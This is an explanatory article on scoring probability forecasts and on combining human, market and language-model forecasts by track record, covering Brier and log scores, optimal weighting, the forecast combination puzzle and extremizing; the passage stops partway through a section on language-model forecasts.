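# Weighting human and AI forecasters by track record in combined forecasts

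## How probability forecasts are scored and combined

A probability forecast states the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. People make these forecasts alone or in teams, prediction markets produce them as prices, and large language models now make them too. Anyone with several forecasts of the same event has to combine them into one, which researchers call the aggregate. An old idea is to give more weight to forecasters with a record of accuracy. This requires a way to measure accuracy and a way to combine the weighted forecasts.

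In spring 2026 Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public events, asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a "designated supply chain risk" on May 1. Suppose a team of experienced human forecasters had put the chance at 30% and a language model had put it at 60%. A prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, stood at 40%. (These three numbers are invented.) Someone who needed a single forecast could take a plain average, 43%, but that would treat the three as equally good, which they may not be.

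### Scoring one forecast

Metaculus resolved (settled) the question as Yes, and a scoring rule turns each forecast and that outcome into a number. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the most common rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. For a yes/no question, the modern Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for both outcomes, so scores calculated with it run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

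Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by misreporting what they believe. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and many natural-looking rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest 17% gets 0.72 points on average and a false 5% gets 0.80. Weighting people by such scores would give the most influence to those who exaggerate.

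The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The table applies both rules to the example and includes the peer score, a relative measure explained below.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Log if Yes | Log if No | Peer if Yes | Peer if No |
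|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 | −49.0 | +35.7 |
| Market | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 | −5.9 | +12.6 |
| Language model | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 | +54.9 | −48.3 |

The model scores best because the answer was Yes, and it would have scored worst had the answer been No. Neither result would be much evidence of skill. If the true chance was 40%, the expected Brier scores were 0.25 for the team, 0.24 for the market and 0.28 for the model. The team's expected score is therefore only 0.01 worse than the market's, but its actual score is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the answer. Because of this noise, differences in skill only become visible over many questions.

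Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 1%, while another gave all ten 65%. The first has a better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.123), but the second has a better average log score (−0.43 against −0.47), because the Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1 and the log penalty has no upper limit. Metaculus uses the log score and limits the penalty by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. Weights based on past scores therefore depend partly on how harshly the user wants to penalize rare, large errors.

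### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw averages also don't account for some questions being much easier than others. A forecaster who mostly answers nearly settled questions will get excellent Brier scores without much insight. *An IRT forecasting model* estimates the forecasters' expertise and the events' difficulty together, the way psychologists analyze school tests.

Metaculus deals with it by scoring forecasters against each other. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. In the example, if the answer is Yes, the model's log score is −0.51 and the other two average −1.06, so the model's peer score is +54.9. The peer scores on any question add up to zero. On its main site, Metaculus averages each forecaster's peer score over the time a question is open, but in its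 bot tournaments it scores only the forecast in place when the question closes.

The head-to-head score applies the same calculation to two forecasters. On a question that resolves Yes, it is 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities for Yes, so the model scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.30) = +69 against the human team. If the question had resolved No, the score would have used their probabilities for No, 40% and 70%, and the model would have scored −56.

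Relative scores are useful only if they cover the same questions. In September 2024, Metaculus found that one of its own bots ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard but first on the table comparing each bot with the site's Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus pays because of their strong records there. Part of the gap came from a question the Pros had never forecast. The bot had given "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and it lost 383 points when "Rockstar" won. Metaculus attributed the rest of the gap mostly to noise.

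Sometimes the forecasters being compared have not answered a common set of questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters answered one batch of questions in July 2024, and the models have mostly answered others since. On questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. Figures in Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, show why this adjustment matters. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.083, better than the market's 0.100 on the same questions. Their score looks worse than the market's only when compared with the 0.077 that market prices earned across the benchmark's whole pool, which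 was easier than their set.

According to Dominus, the institute tested such adjustments on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score correlated with true skill at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment is still an estimate, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison with the 2024 panel partly "extrapolated". That description is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result.

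### Combining the forecasts

Researchers often combine probability forecasts using the mean, the median or the linear pool. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number, and the median is the middle value when they are sorted. The linear pool is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1.

The log-odds pool converts each probability p into its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), takes a weighted sum s, and converts s back to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In log odds, 50% is 0, the model's 60% is +0.405, the market's 40% is −0.405 and the team's 30% is −0.847. With equal weights of one third, the sum is −0.282, which corresponds to 43.0%.

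| Rule | Weights (team, market, model) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | equal | 43.3% |
| Median | none | 40.0% |
| Linear pool | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 39.0% |
| Linear pool | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 48.0% |
| Log-odds pool | equal | 43.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 38.6% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.8% |

In this example, the weights matter far more than the formula, since reversing them moves the aggregate by about nine points, while switching from the linear to the log-odds pool moves it by less than half a point. The formula matters more when a forecaster is very confident. If the human team had said 1% instead of 30%, the mean would be 34%, the equally weighted log-odds pool 18%, and the median still 40%. The drop from 30% to 1% is large in log odds but modest in probability, and the median ignores how far the lowest forecast is from the others. A user who picks the log-odds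 pool assumes that extreme forecasts usually have good reasons behind them.

### Three uses of a track record

The simplest way to use track records is to keep the forecasters with the best ones and weight them equally. Dropping the language model from the example leaves a mean of 35%, and dropping the human team leaves 50%. Metaculus builds its team of bots this way. For the spring 2026 tournament, it ranked the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered, took the top ten, and compared the median of their forecasts with the Pros' on 99 other questions. Using separate questions matters because a bot that did well on the first set by luck can't be expected to be lucky again on the second.

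Choosing which forecasters to include can matter a great deal when their skill varies widely. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots scored −0.26 head-to-head against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a yes/no question, a team scores roughly −12 if it gives the actual outcome a 44% probability and its opponent gives it 50%.

Weighting keeps more forecasters and gives them unequal influence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. They split resolved questions into two halves, find the weights that give the lowest Brier score on one half, then score the aggregate on the other half with those weights fixed. A track record can also be used to correct the aggregate after forecasts are combined. If events that past aggregates put at 70% happened 80% of the time, the user can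 raise the next 70% forecast. Brier had already compared forecast and observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The best-known correction for aggregates is extremizing, which moves them away from 50%. In a log-odds pool, increasing the weights is enough to do this. Doubling all three equal weights in the example changes the aggregate from 43% to 36%.

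### What a language model's record measures

Weighting by track record assumes that the forecaster who earned the record is the one making the new forecast. That is close enough to true for a person, but a language model forecasts as part of a bot, an automated system with several components. The standard bots that Metaculus runs search for news about the question and put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The bot repeats this five times and submits an aggregate of the five answers. Outside developers build more elaborate systems that run several searches in parallel and use more than one model.

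Changing any of these parts can change the accuracy. In the spring 2026 tournament, a standard bot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort averaged 11.3 peer points against the other standard bots, while the same bot at the ordinary setting averaged 4.6. Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the high-effort version scored higher in all eight. The information supplied can matter even more. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price in the prompt. On the benchmark's index, where a constant 50% forecast scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, as Dominus reports. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models' score with the price therefore largely reflects the market's accuracy, and a user who combined their forecasts with the market's would be counting the market twice.

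Some changes have no visible effect. Metaculus also ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and found differences small enough to be noise. But nobody can tell in advance which changes are harmless, so Peng and colleagues define a forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it receives, and treat a change in any of the three as creating a new forecaster.

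That definition leaves most bots with short records. Even after a full season of 297 questions in spring 2026, Metaculus could not separate the ten leading bots. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. Developers can lengthen a bot's record quickly by running it on old questions, but the bot may get the answers from its training data or search tool. This problem, called contamination, makes the bot look better than it is.

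Live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, avoid the problem, but scoring them means waiting for the answers, and bots change in the meantime. Metaculus let outside developers switch their bots to newer models in the middle of the season, so one bot's score can cover several models used in succession. An unchanged bot's record can also stop being valid, because accuracy tends to fall as the training data go out of date. For this reason, Metaculus's separate leaderboard of models counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast.

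## Theory: how much weight a better record should earn

Suppose a human team and a language model have long, trustworthy track records. They have answered the same several hundred questions, neither has changed, and the team has been somewhat more accurate. The team's forecasts should count for more than the model's, but it isn't obvious whether they should get 55% of the weight or 95%. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), the paper that started this field of research, showed that the right weight depends on how large each forecaster's errors are and how often the two make the same errors.

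### The best weights for two forecasters

Let a forecast's error be the gap between the probability and the event's true chance, and assume that each forecaster's errors average out to zero over many questions. If the team gets weight w and the model gets 1 − w, the error of the linear pool is w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂, where e₁ is the team's error and e₂ is the model's. The variance of that error (its average square) is

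w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two forecasters' errors, and r is the correlation between them. As w changes, the variance follows a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the curve is at

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Suppose the team's errors have a variance of 0.04 (a typical miss of 20 percentage points) and the model's have a variance of 0.05 (a typical miss of 22 points). If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives the team 0.0366 / 0.0632, or 58%, of the weight. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

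| Correlation of errors | Team's best weight | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.0222 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.0288 | 0.0292 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 0.0352 | 0.0359 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 0.0390 | 0.0404 |
| 0.894 | 100% | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |
| 0.95 | 149% | 0.0388 | 0.0437 |

Each forecaster's own accuracy is the same in every row, yet the team's best weight ranges from 56% to 149%. The model's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.894 here. At that point, when the team is 10 points too high, the model is also 10 points too high on average, and it adds further errors of its own. Above 0.894, the model tends to exaggerate the team's errors, so the best aggregate moves from the team's forecast away from the model's. At a correlation of 0.95, if the team said 60%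 and the model said 70%, the aggregate would be 55%. Using a negative weight takes a lot of confidence in the estimated correlation, and many methods don't allow one, so they would give the model a weight of zero.

Adding a worse forecast can improve a better one, which Wallis (2011) remarks in *Combining forecasts* might have seemed counterintuitive. At a correlation of 0.3, adding the model cuts the error variance from the team's 0.0400 to 0.0288. Bates and Granger found a similar effect in two sets of monthly forecasts of airline traffic. The two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and the plain average of the two forecasts had 150 (figures reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026).

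In the upper rows of the table, equal weights do almost as well as the best weights. At a correlation of 0.3 they give 0.0292, so nearly all of the benefit comes from using both forecasts rather than from getting the weights exactly right. This stops being true at high correlations, and above about 0.78 the plain average is worse than the team alone.

With more than two forecasters, the best weights depend on the correlation between every pair, and the most accurate forecaster may not deserve the most weight. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that equal weights are best when each forecaster's error variance, plus its covariances with all the others, comes to the same total. (A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) Suppose two language models each have an error variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while a human team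 has a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.22 with each model. All three totals are about 0.07, so the team should get about a third of the weight despite having the worst record. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among real language models, where the model ranked third of five on its own was the hardest to replace in the best combination.

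### Average error minus spread

Krogh and Vedelsby proved an identity in 1994 that explains why averaging helps at all. They were working on neural networks, but it applies to any set of forecasts. If the forecasts pᵢ have the mean p̄ and the outcome is y, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 away from the average of 0.7, so the variance is 0.01. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If the event had not happened, the forecasters' average squared error would have been 0.50, and the squared error of the average forecast would have been 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. The variance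 doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone can calculate it before the question resolves.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that also covers unequal weights. Each forecaster's error equals the aggregate's error plus the forecaster's difference from the aggregate. Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average cancels the cross terms, because the weighted differences from a weighted average sum to zero.

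The combined forecast can therefore never score worse than its members do on average, although it can score worse than the best one. In the example, the forecast of 0.8 had a squared error of 0.04. Giving that forecaster 75% of the weight produces an aggregate of 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625 (the average error of 0.07 minus the spread of 0.0075). Like any weighting by track record, this lowers the average error, here from 0.10 to 0.07, but also reduces the spread, here by a quarter.

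Disagreement alone does not improve the aggregate, however. If a third forecaster says 0.1, the spread rises from 0.01 to 0.087, but the average error rises from 0.10 to 0.337, and the equally weighted aggregate's error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A forecaster is worth adding if it disagrees with the others without being much less accurate. Forecasters whose errors are unrelated disagree more often, so low correlation between errors has the same benefit. For the team and the model at a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the average spread of 0.0158 from the average error of 0.045 gives the 0.0292 in the table.

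*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the result beyond squared error. Plain averaging also often reduces error in practice. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, collected 30 comparisons, in which equally weighted combinations had errors 12.5% lower on average than the typical individual forecast, with a range of 3% to 24%.

### The forecast combination puzzle

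Bates and Granger's formula gives the best weights when the size and correlation of the forecasters' errors are known. In practice, people estimate these from past questions, and the resulting weights often do worse than equal weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating weights from a limited record. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supply the algebra. An estimated weight would come out differently on a different set of past questions. If it is right on average and unrelated to the errors in the new forecasts, the variation raises the aggregate's error variance by

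(variance of the weight) × (variance of the gap between the two forecasters' errors)

For the team and the model at a correlation of 0.3, the second factor is 0.0632. Equal weights have no such variation, but they are about 8 points away from the best weight of 58%, which adds 0.08² × 0.0632, or 0.0004, to the expected squared error. Estimated weights add their squared standard error times the same factor, so they beat equal weights only if their standard error is smaller than 8 points, the distance between the best weight and 50%.

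Getting the standard error that low takes many questions, because nobody can observe an event's true chance. The user has to measure errors against outcomes, which include luck that affects both forecasters equally. Suppose luck adds 0.15 to everyone's Brier score, roughly what it would add if every event had an 18% or 82% chance. The team's expected Brier score is then 0.19 and the model's is 0.20. The best weight is still 58%, since shared luck cancels out of the formula, but the luck makes that weight harder to estimate. According to Elliott and Liao, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past observations raises the squared error above its lowest achievable level by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T. For the team and the model, this implies a standard error of about 17 points after 100 questions, 10 points after 297 (a full season of Metaculus's spring tournament), and 8 points after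 about 450.

Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring correlations when estimating weights, and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of its mean squared error. These weights also can't be negative. Their recommendation can be consistent with the earlier result that correlation matters as much as accuracy, because a short record can leave the correlation too uncertain to use. A user may still know something about correlations without estimating them. For example, two bots that run on the same language model and read the same news are likely to make the same mistakes, so it is reasonable to count them as little more than one forecaster.

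Claeskens and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation. They generated series in which each value depended on the previous two, and combined a forecast based on the latest value with a forecast based on the one before it. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the full formula gave an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did, while weights that ignored the correlation came within about 1% of equal weights. When the forecasts differed most in accuracy, the error variance was 2.71 with equal weights, 2.32 with weights that ignored the correlation, and 2.28 with the full formula. In one setting between these extremes, the full formula gave the forecasts average weights of 27% and 73% but was only as accurate as equal weights.

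*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another explanation, arguing that the usual statistical tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. Uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models can hide even large differences caused by the weights. If so, some studies that found no benefit from weighting may not have been able to detect one. This is compatible with the estimation-error explanation, but it makes a failure to beat the average weaker evidence that weights are useless.

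### Evidence from economic forecasters

Central bank surveys of professional economists on growth and inflation provide some of the longest track records. The economists forecast quantities rather than probabilities, but the algebra of squared errors is the same.

*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the European Central Bank's survey to compare the plain average with many alternatives, including weights based on past performance and estimates of the optimal weights. Only a few of the alternatives beat the plain average for GDP growth and unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. With so many methods tried, some will win by luck. After correcting for this, the researchers cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last.

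Elliott and Liao ran a larger test on survey forecasts of US real GDP from 1968 to 2019. They estimated optimal weights for all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had made forecasts for more than 40 of the same periods. These weights necessarily beat the plain average on the data used to estimate them, but on new data they did worse than the plain average in about half of the groups.

One reason is that the forecasters were so alike. Their error variances were similar, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated, mostly strongly. To see how much the best weights could gain among such forecasters, Elliott and Liao then drew random sets of positive correlations between equally accurate forecasters. Even when the best weights were known exactly, they usually improved on equal weights by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, the accuracy lost by estimating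 the weights exceeded this gain in nearly all cases, and with 200 observations it did so in about 90%. These draws left out cases where some forecaster's best weight was negative. When Elliott and Liao included such cases, estimated weights beat the plain average in their simulations with 100 observations.

US presidential elections happen only every four years, so they provide even shorter records than economic surveys. Graefe, of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München, reanalyzed a study that had recommended Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging, which weights forecasts by past performance. The method's error in forecasting US presidential elections was 31% higher than the plain average's.

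Some tests do favor weighting. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the unweighted average. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, got good results on the euro-area survey with estimated optimal weights when they required the weights to be positive and add up to one. That requirement rules out the most extreme weights, which often come from estimation error. The evidence against unrestricted optimal weights is therefore stronger than the evidence against more cautious weighting.

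### When unequal weights should win

A large difference in skill makes weighting worthwhile much sooner. The table extends the example of the team and the model to larger gaps in accuracy, with the correlation still at 0.3 and the contribution of luck at 0.15.

| Expected Brier scores | Best weight on the better forecaster | Weight from inverse Brier scores | Questions needed for estimated weights to match equal ones |
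|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 and 0.20 | 58% | 51% | about 450 |
| 0.18 and 0.21 | 73% | 54% | about 50 |
| 0.17 and 0.23 | 89% | 58% | about 15 |

The approximation is rough for records as short as 15 questions, but the difference between the rows is too large for that to explain. The third column shows a drawback of inverse-error weights on yes/no questions. Luck makes up most of both Brier scores, so the weights stay close to equal even when one forecaster is far better. Someone who can estimate luck's contribution, for instance from a very accurate market's scores on the same questions, could subtract it before computing the weights.

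Differences this large are less likely among professional economists than in an open tournament like Metaculus's, where the ten best bots far outscored the full field. The economic evidence for equal weights comes from people of similar skill, so it is little help in deciding whether to average all the entrants in such a tournament.

Larger groups need longer track records. Weighting ten forecasters means estimating nine independent weights, compared with one for a pair, so the same percentage gain requires nine times as many questions. Selecting some forecasters and averaging them equally avoids much of this extra data requirement, since the user only has to decide whom to include. Elliott and Liao consider forecasters who are equally accurate, whose errors are never negatively correlated, and none of whom deserves a negative weight. They show that equal weights then lose the most accuracy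 when the best approach is to drop some forecasters and average the rest. They tested a method that compares the past errors of different subsets and keeps the subset with the most accurate average. In a simulation with eight forecasters, of whom only two deserved any weight, this method had a mean squared error of 1.53, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for the average of all eight. With randomly drawn correlations, the average of all eight was best at 1.41, followed by the subset method at 1.45 and estimated weights at 1.49. Selection was therefore safer than estimating weights, though it was still slightly less accurate than equal weights when no forecaster was worth dropping.

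Finally, all these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. If a forecaster's relative accuracy changes, including older questions biases its weight, but leaving them out makes the weight noisier. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes a related problem in inflation surveys, where forecasters come and go but most methods of estimating weights treat the group as fixed. Language-model bots change more often than professional economists do, so weighting them probably requires more caution. One compromise is shrinkage, which pulls each forecaster's measured accuracy toward a prior expectation and can keep the weights closer to equal while records are short.

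Even perfectly estimated weights can't recover everything the forecasters know. Wallis, following Granger, considers forecasters who share some public information and each have some private information. A plain average includes the public information in full, because every forecast contains it, but divides the contribution of each private piece by the number of forecasters. In that setting, no set of weights that adds up to one produces the forecast that someone with all the information would make.

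## Extremizing: moving a combined forecast away from 50%

Suppose three forecasters would each say 50% without any evidence, and each says 70% after looking into the question. Any weighted average of their forecasts is also 70%. That is the right answer if all three read the same article. If each found separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would be more confident than any of them. Extremizing accounts for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%.

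### The formula

The usual method raises the aggregate's odds, p/(1 − p), to a power a:

extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1 the forecast stays the same. Larger values push it toward 0% or 100%, and values below 1 pull it toward 50%. A 70% forecast has odds of 7 to 3. With a = 2 the odds become 49 to 9, or 84%.

Fully independent evidence would justify moving the combined forecast further from 50%. Starting from even odds, each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together, the three pieces of evidence multiply them by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which gives 93%. Extremizing with a = 3 gives the same result.

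In log odds, the formula multiplies the aggregate by a, so a log-odds pool extremizes whenever its weights add up to more than one. Weights of 2/3 for each of the three forecasters give 84%, and weights of 1 give 93%. Peng and colleagues let the weights in their log-odds pools be any nonnegative numbers, so they choose the amount of extremizing together with the relative weights.

A plain log-odds mean, with weights that add up to one, does not extremize in this sense. It is often further from 50% than the ordinary mean, but it still combines three forecasts of 70% into 70%.

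### Why averages are too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) first argue that random errors pull the mean forecast toward 50% because the probability scale is bounded. If the best possible forecast is 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. For example, forecasts of 81%, 95% and 99% have a mean of 92%, although 81% and 99% are about equally far from 95% in log odds. The median and the log-odds mean are both 95%, so using either one avoids most of this problem.

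The researchers were surprised to find that extremizing improved the median too. Their explanation is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone with one or two strong clues might be nearly certain if there were no other evidence, but gives a more moderate forecast because the missing evidence could point the other way. In the researchers' model, forecasters multiply their log odds by some number c below 1, and extremizing with a = 1/c undoes this. If everyone halves their log odds, the right value of a is 2.

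Forecasters who do this can each be well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time. Their moderation is right for what each of them knows but excessive for what the group knows, because the group has some of the evidence that each member lacks.

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a linear pool (a weighted average) of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. Suppose half of all questions resolve Yes, and two forecasters each get an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts 70% or 30% and is calibrated. When both forecast 70%, their average is 70%, but the event happens 84% of the time.

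The reason is similar to the one that makes averaging reduce error. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. If someone fits a straight line predicting outcomes from the average forecast, its slope is

(average variance of the individual forecasts) / (variance of the average forecast)

Unless the forecasters always agree, averaging reduces the variance, so the slope is above 1 and outcomes are more extreme than the average forecast. In the example, the slope is 0.04/0.0232, or 1.72. Multiplying the 20-point distance between 50% and 70% by 1.72 gives about 34 points, so the correct forecast is 84%.

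### How much extremizing human forecasts needed

Baron and colleagues estimated the value of *a* using data from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. That year, 1,973 people forecast international events. The researchers split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise, then found the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score over 80 questions with two possible answers.

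| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and the forecasts of self-described experts, who probably had more of the available evidence, needed less than those of the others. The experts' forecasts had the better Brier score before extremizing but the worse one after it, so someone choosing between the groups by their raw track records would have picked the group whose extremized forecasts were less accurate.

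These gains of 9% to 29% are probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same questions they used to choose a. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most damage on questions like that. The estimates of a are also uncertain. Dropping one question at a time changed them by 0.03 to 0.09, which implies standard errors about nine times as large, or roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The difference between experts and others could therefore be partly due to chance.

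In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter formula that averages the log odds and multiplies the result by *a*. They used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula was more accurate than several common alternatives, including the mean and the median. The best values of *a* ranged from 1.16, which turns 70% into 73%, to 3.92, which turns 70% into 97%.

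### Shared information

Satopää (2014) argues that forecasters differ mainly because they have different information. The evidence is that aggregates become more accurate when they can move outside the range of the individual forecasts. If forecasters were instead all estimating the same probability with some random error, the best estimate would be somewhere in the middle of their forecasts, so extremizing for missing information would make no sense.

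If so, the right value of *a* depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts forecast whether the next flip will be heads. Each has seen one earlier flip, which came up heads, so each says 2/3. The right aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips.

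Even with different flips, the right a is only 1.58, whereas the earlier rule for independent evidence gives 2 and a forecast of 80%. That rule applies only when each piece of evidence bears directly on the outcome. Here the two flips only give information about the coin, and the next flip would be uncertain even if the experts knew the coin's bias exactly. Baron and colleagues expect questions with more unavoidable uncertainty to need less extremizing, so using a single a for all questions is a compromise.

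Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a linear version of extremizing, which multiplies the distance between the weighted average and the long-run average outcome. The slope formula gives a rough estimate of this multiplier. For n calibrated forecasters whose forecasts vary equally, the estimate is n / (1 + (n − 1)k), where k is the correlation between any two forecasters' forecasts. With three forecasters, the multiplier is 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, but only 1.07 if it is 0.9. Because k is the correlation between forecasts rather than errors, a user can measure it before any question resolves.

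### Choosing an amount when the overlap is unknown

Moderate extremizing protects against large mistakes in either direction. For the same three forecasts of 70%, the table shows how much each choice of a would add to the expected Brier score in two extreme cases.

| a | Aggregate | Added error if all read the same article | Added error if evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 | 0.052 |
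| 1.73 | 81% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.052 | 0 |

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden looked for rules for combining forecasts that would perform well even if an adversary chose what each expert knew. No rule can guarantee much without some restriction, so they assumed diminishing returns, meaning that an expert's information is worth less when more of the other experts' information is already available. Under that assumption, averaging the forecasts and moving the average away from the prior by a fixed factor gives a better guarantee than averaging alone.

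They propose a factor of √3, or about 1.73. It matches the safest row of the table only by coincidence, because their factor multiplies the distance from the prior in probability, not in log odds. Their method would turn 70% into 85%. It can also produce impossible forecasts, such as 119% from an average of 90%, so people often apply the factor to log odds instead.

### Extremizing away from the base rate

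The standard formula treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, which isn't realistic on most forecasting sites. For example, about 70% of the yes/no questions on the main Metaculus site resolve No, so a forecaster who knew only this would say 30%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* instead defines extremizing as moving the average forecast away from the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen.

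Extremizing from a base rate instead of 50% can reverse the direction of the adjustment. In the Anthropic supply chain example, doubling the weights, which extremizes from 50%, lowered the log-odds mean from 43% to 36%. Doubling its log-odds distance from a base rate of 30% instead raises it to 57%. The forecast of 43% is above the base rate, which means that the forecasters found evidence for Yes, but extremizing from 50% treats it as evidence for No.

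The same work describes cases where the average should move toward the base rate, which it calls antiextremizing. Its method for combining forecasts did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It antiextremized much more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. This is consistent with Ranjan and Gneiting's result about the average's performance over many questions, because an average that is too cautious overall can still be too confident on particular questions.

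### Language models: shared evidence and hedging

There are reasons to extremize combined forecasts from language models less, and also reasons to extremize them more. The models train on much of the same text and often find the same articles, so agreement among several of them may add little evidence, which favors extremizing less.

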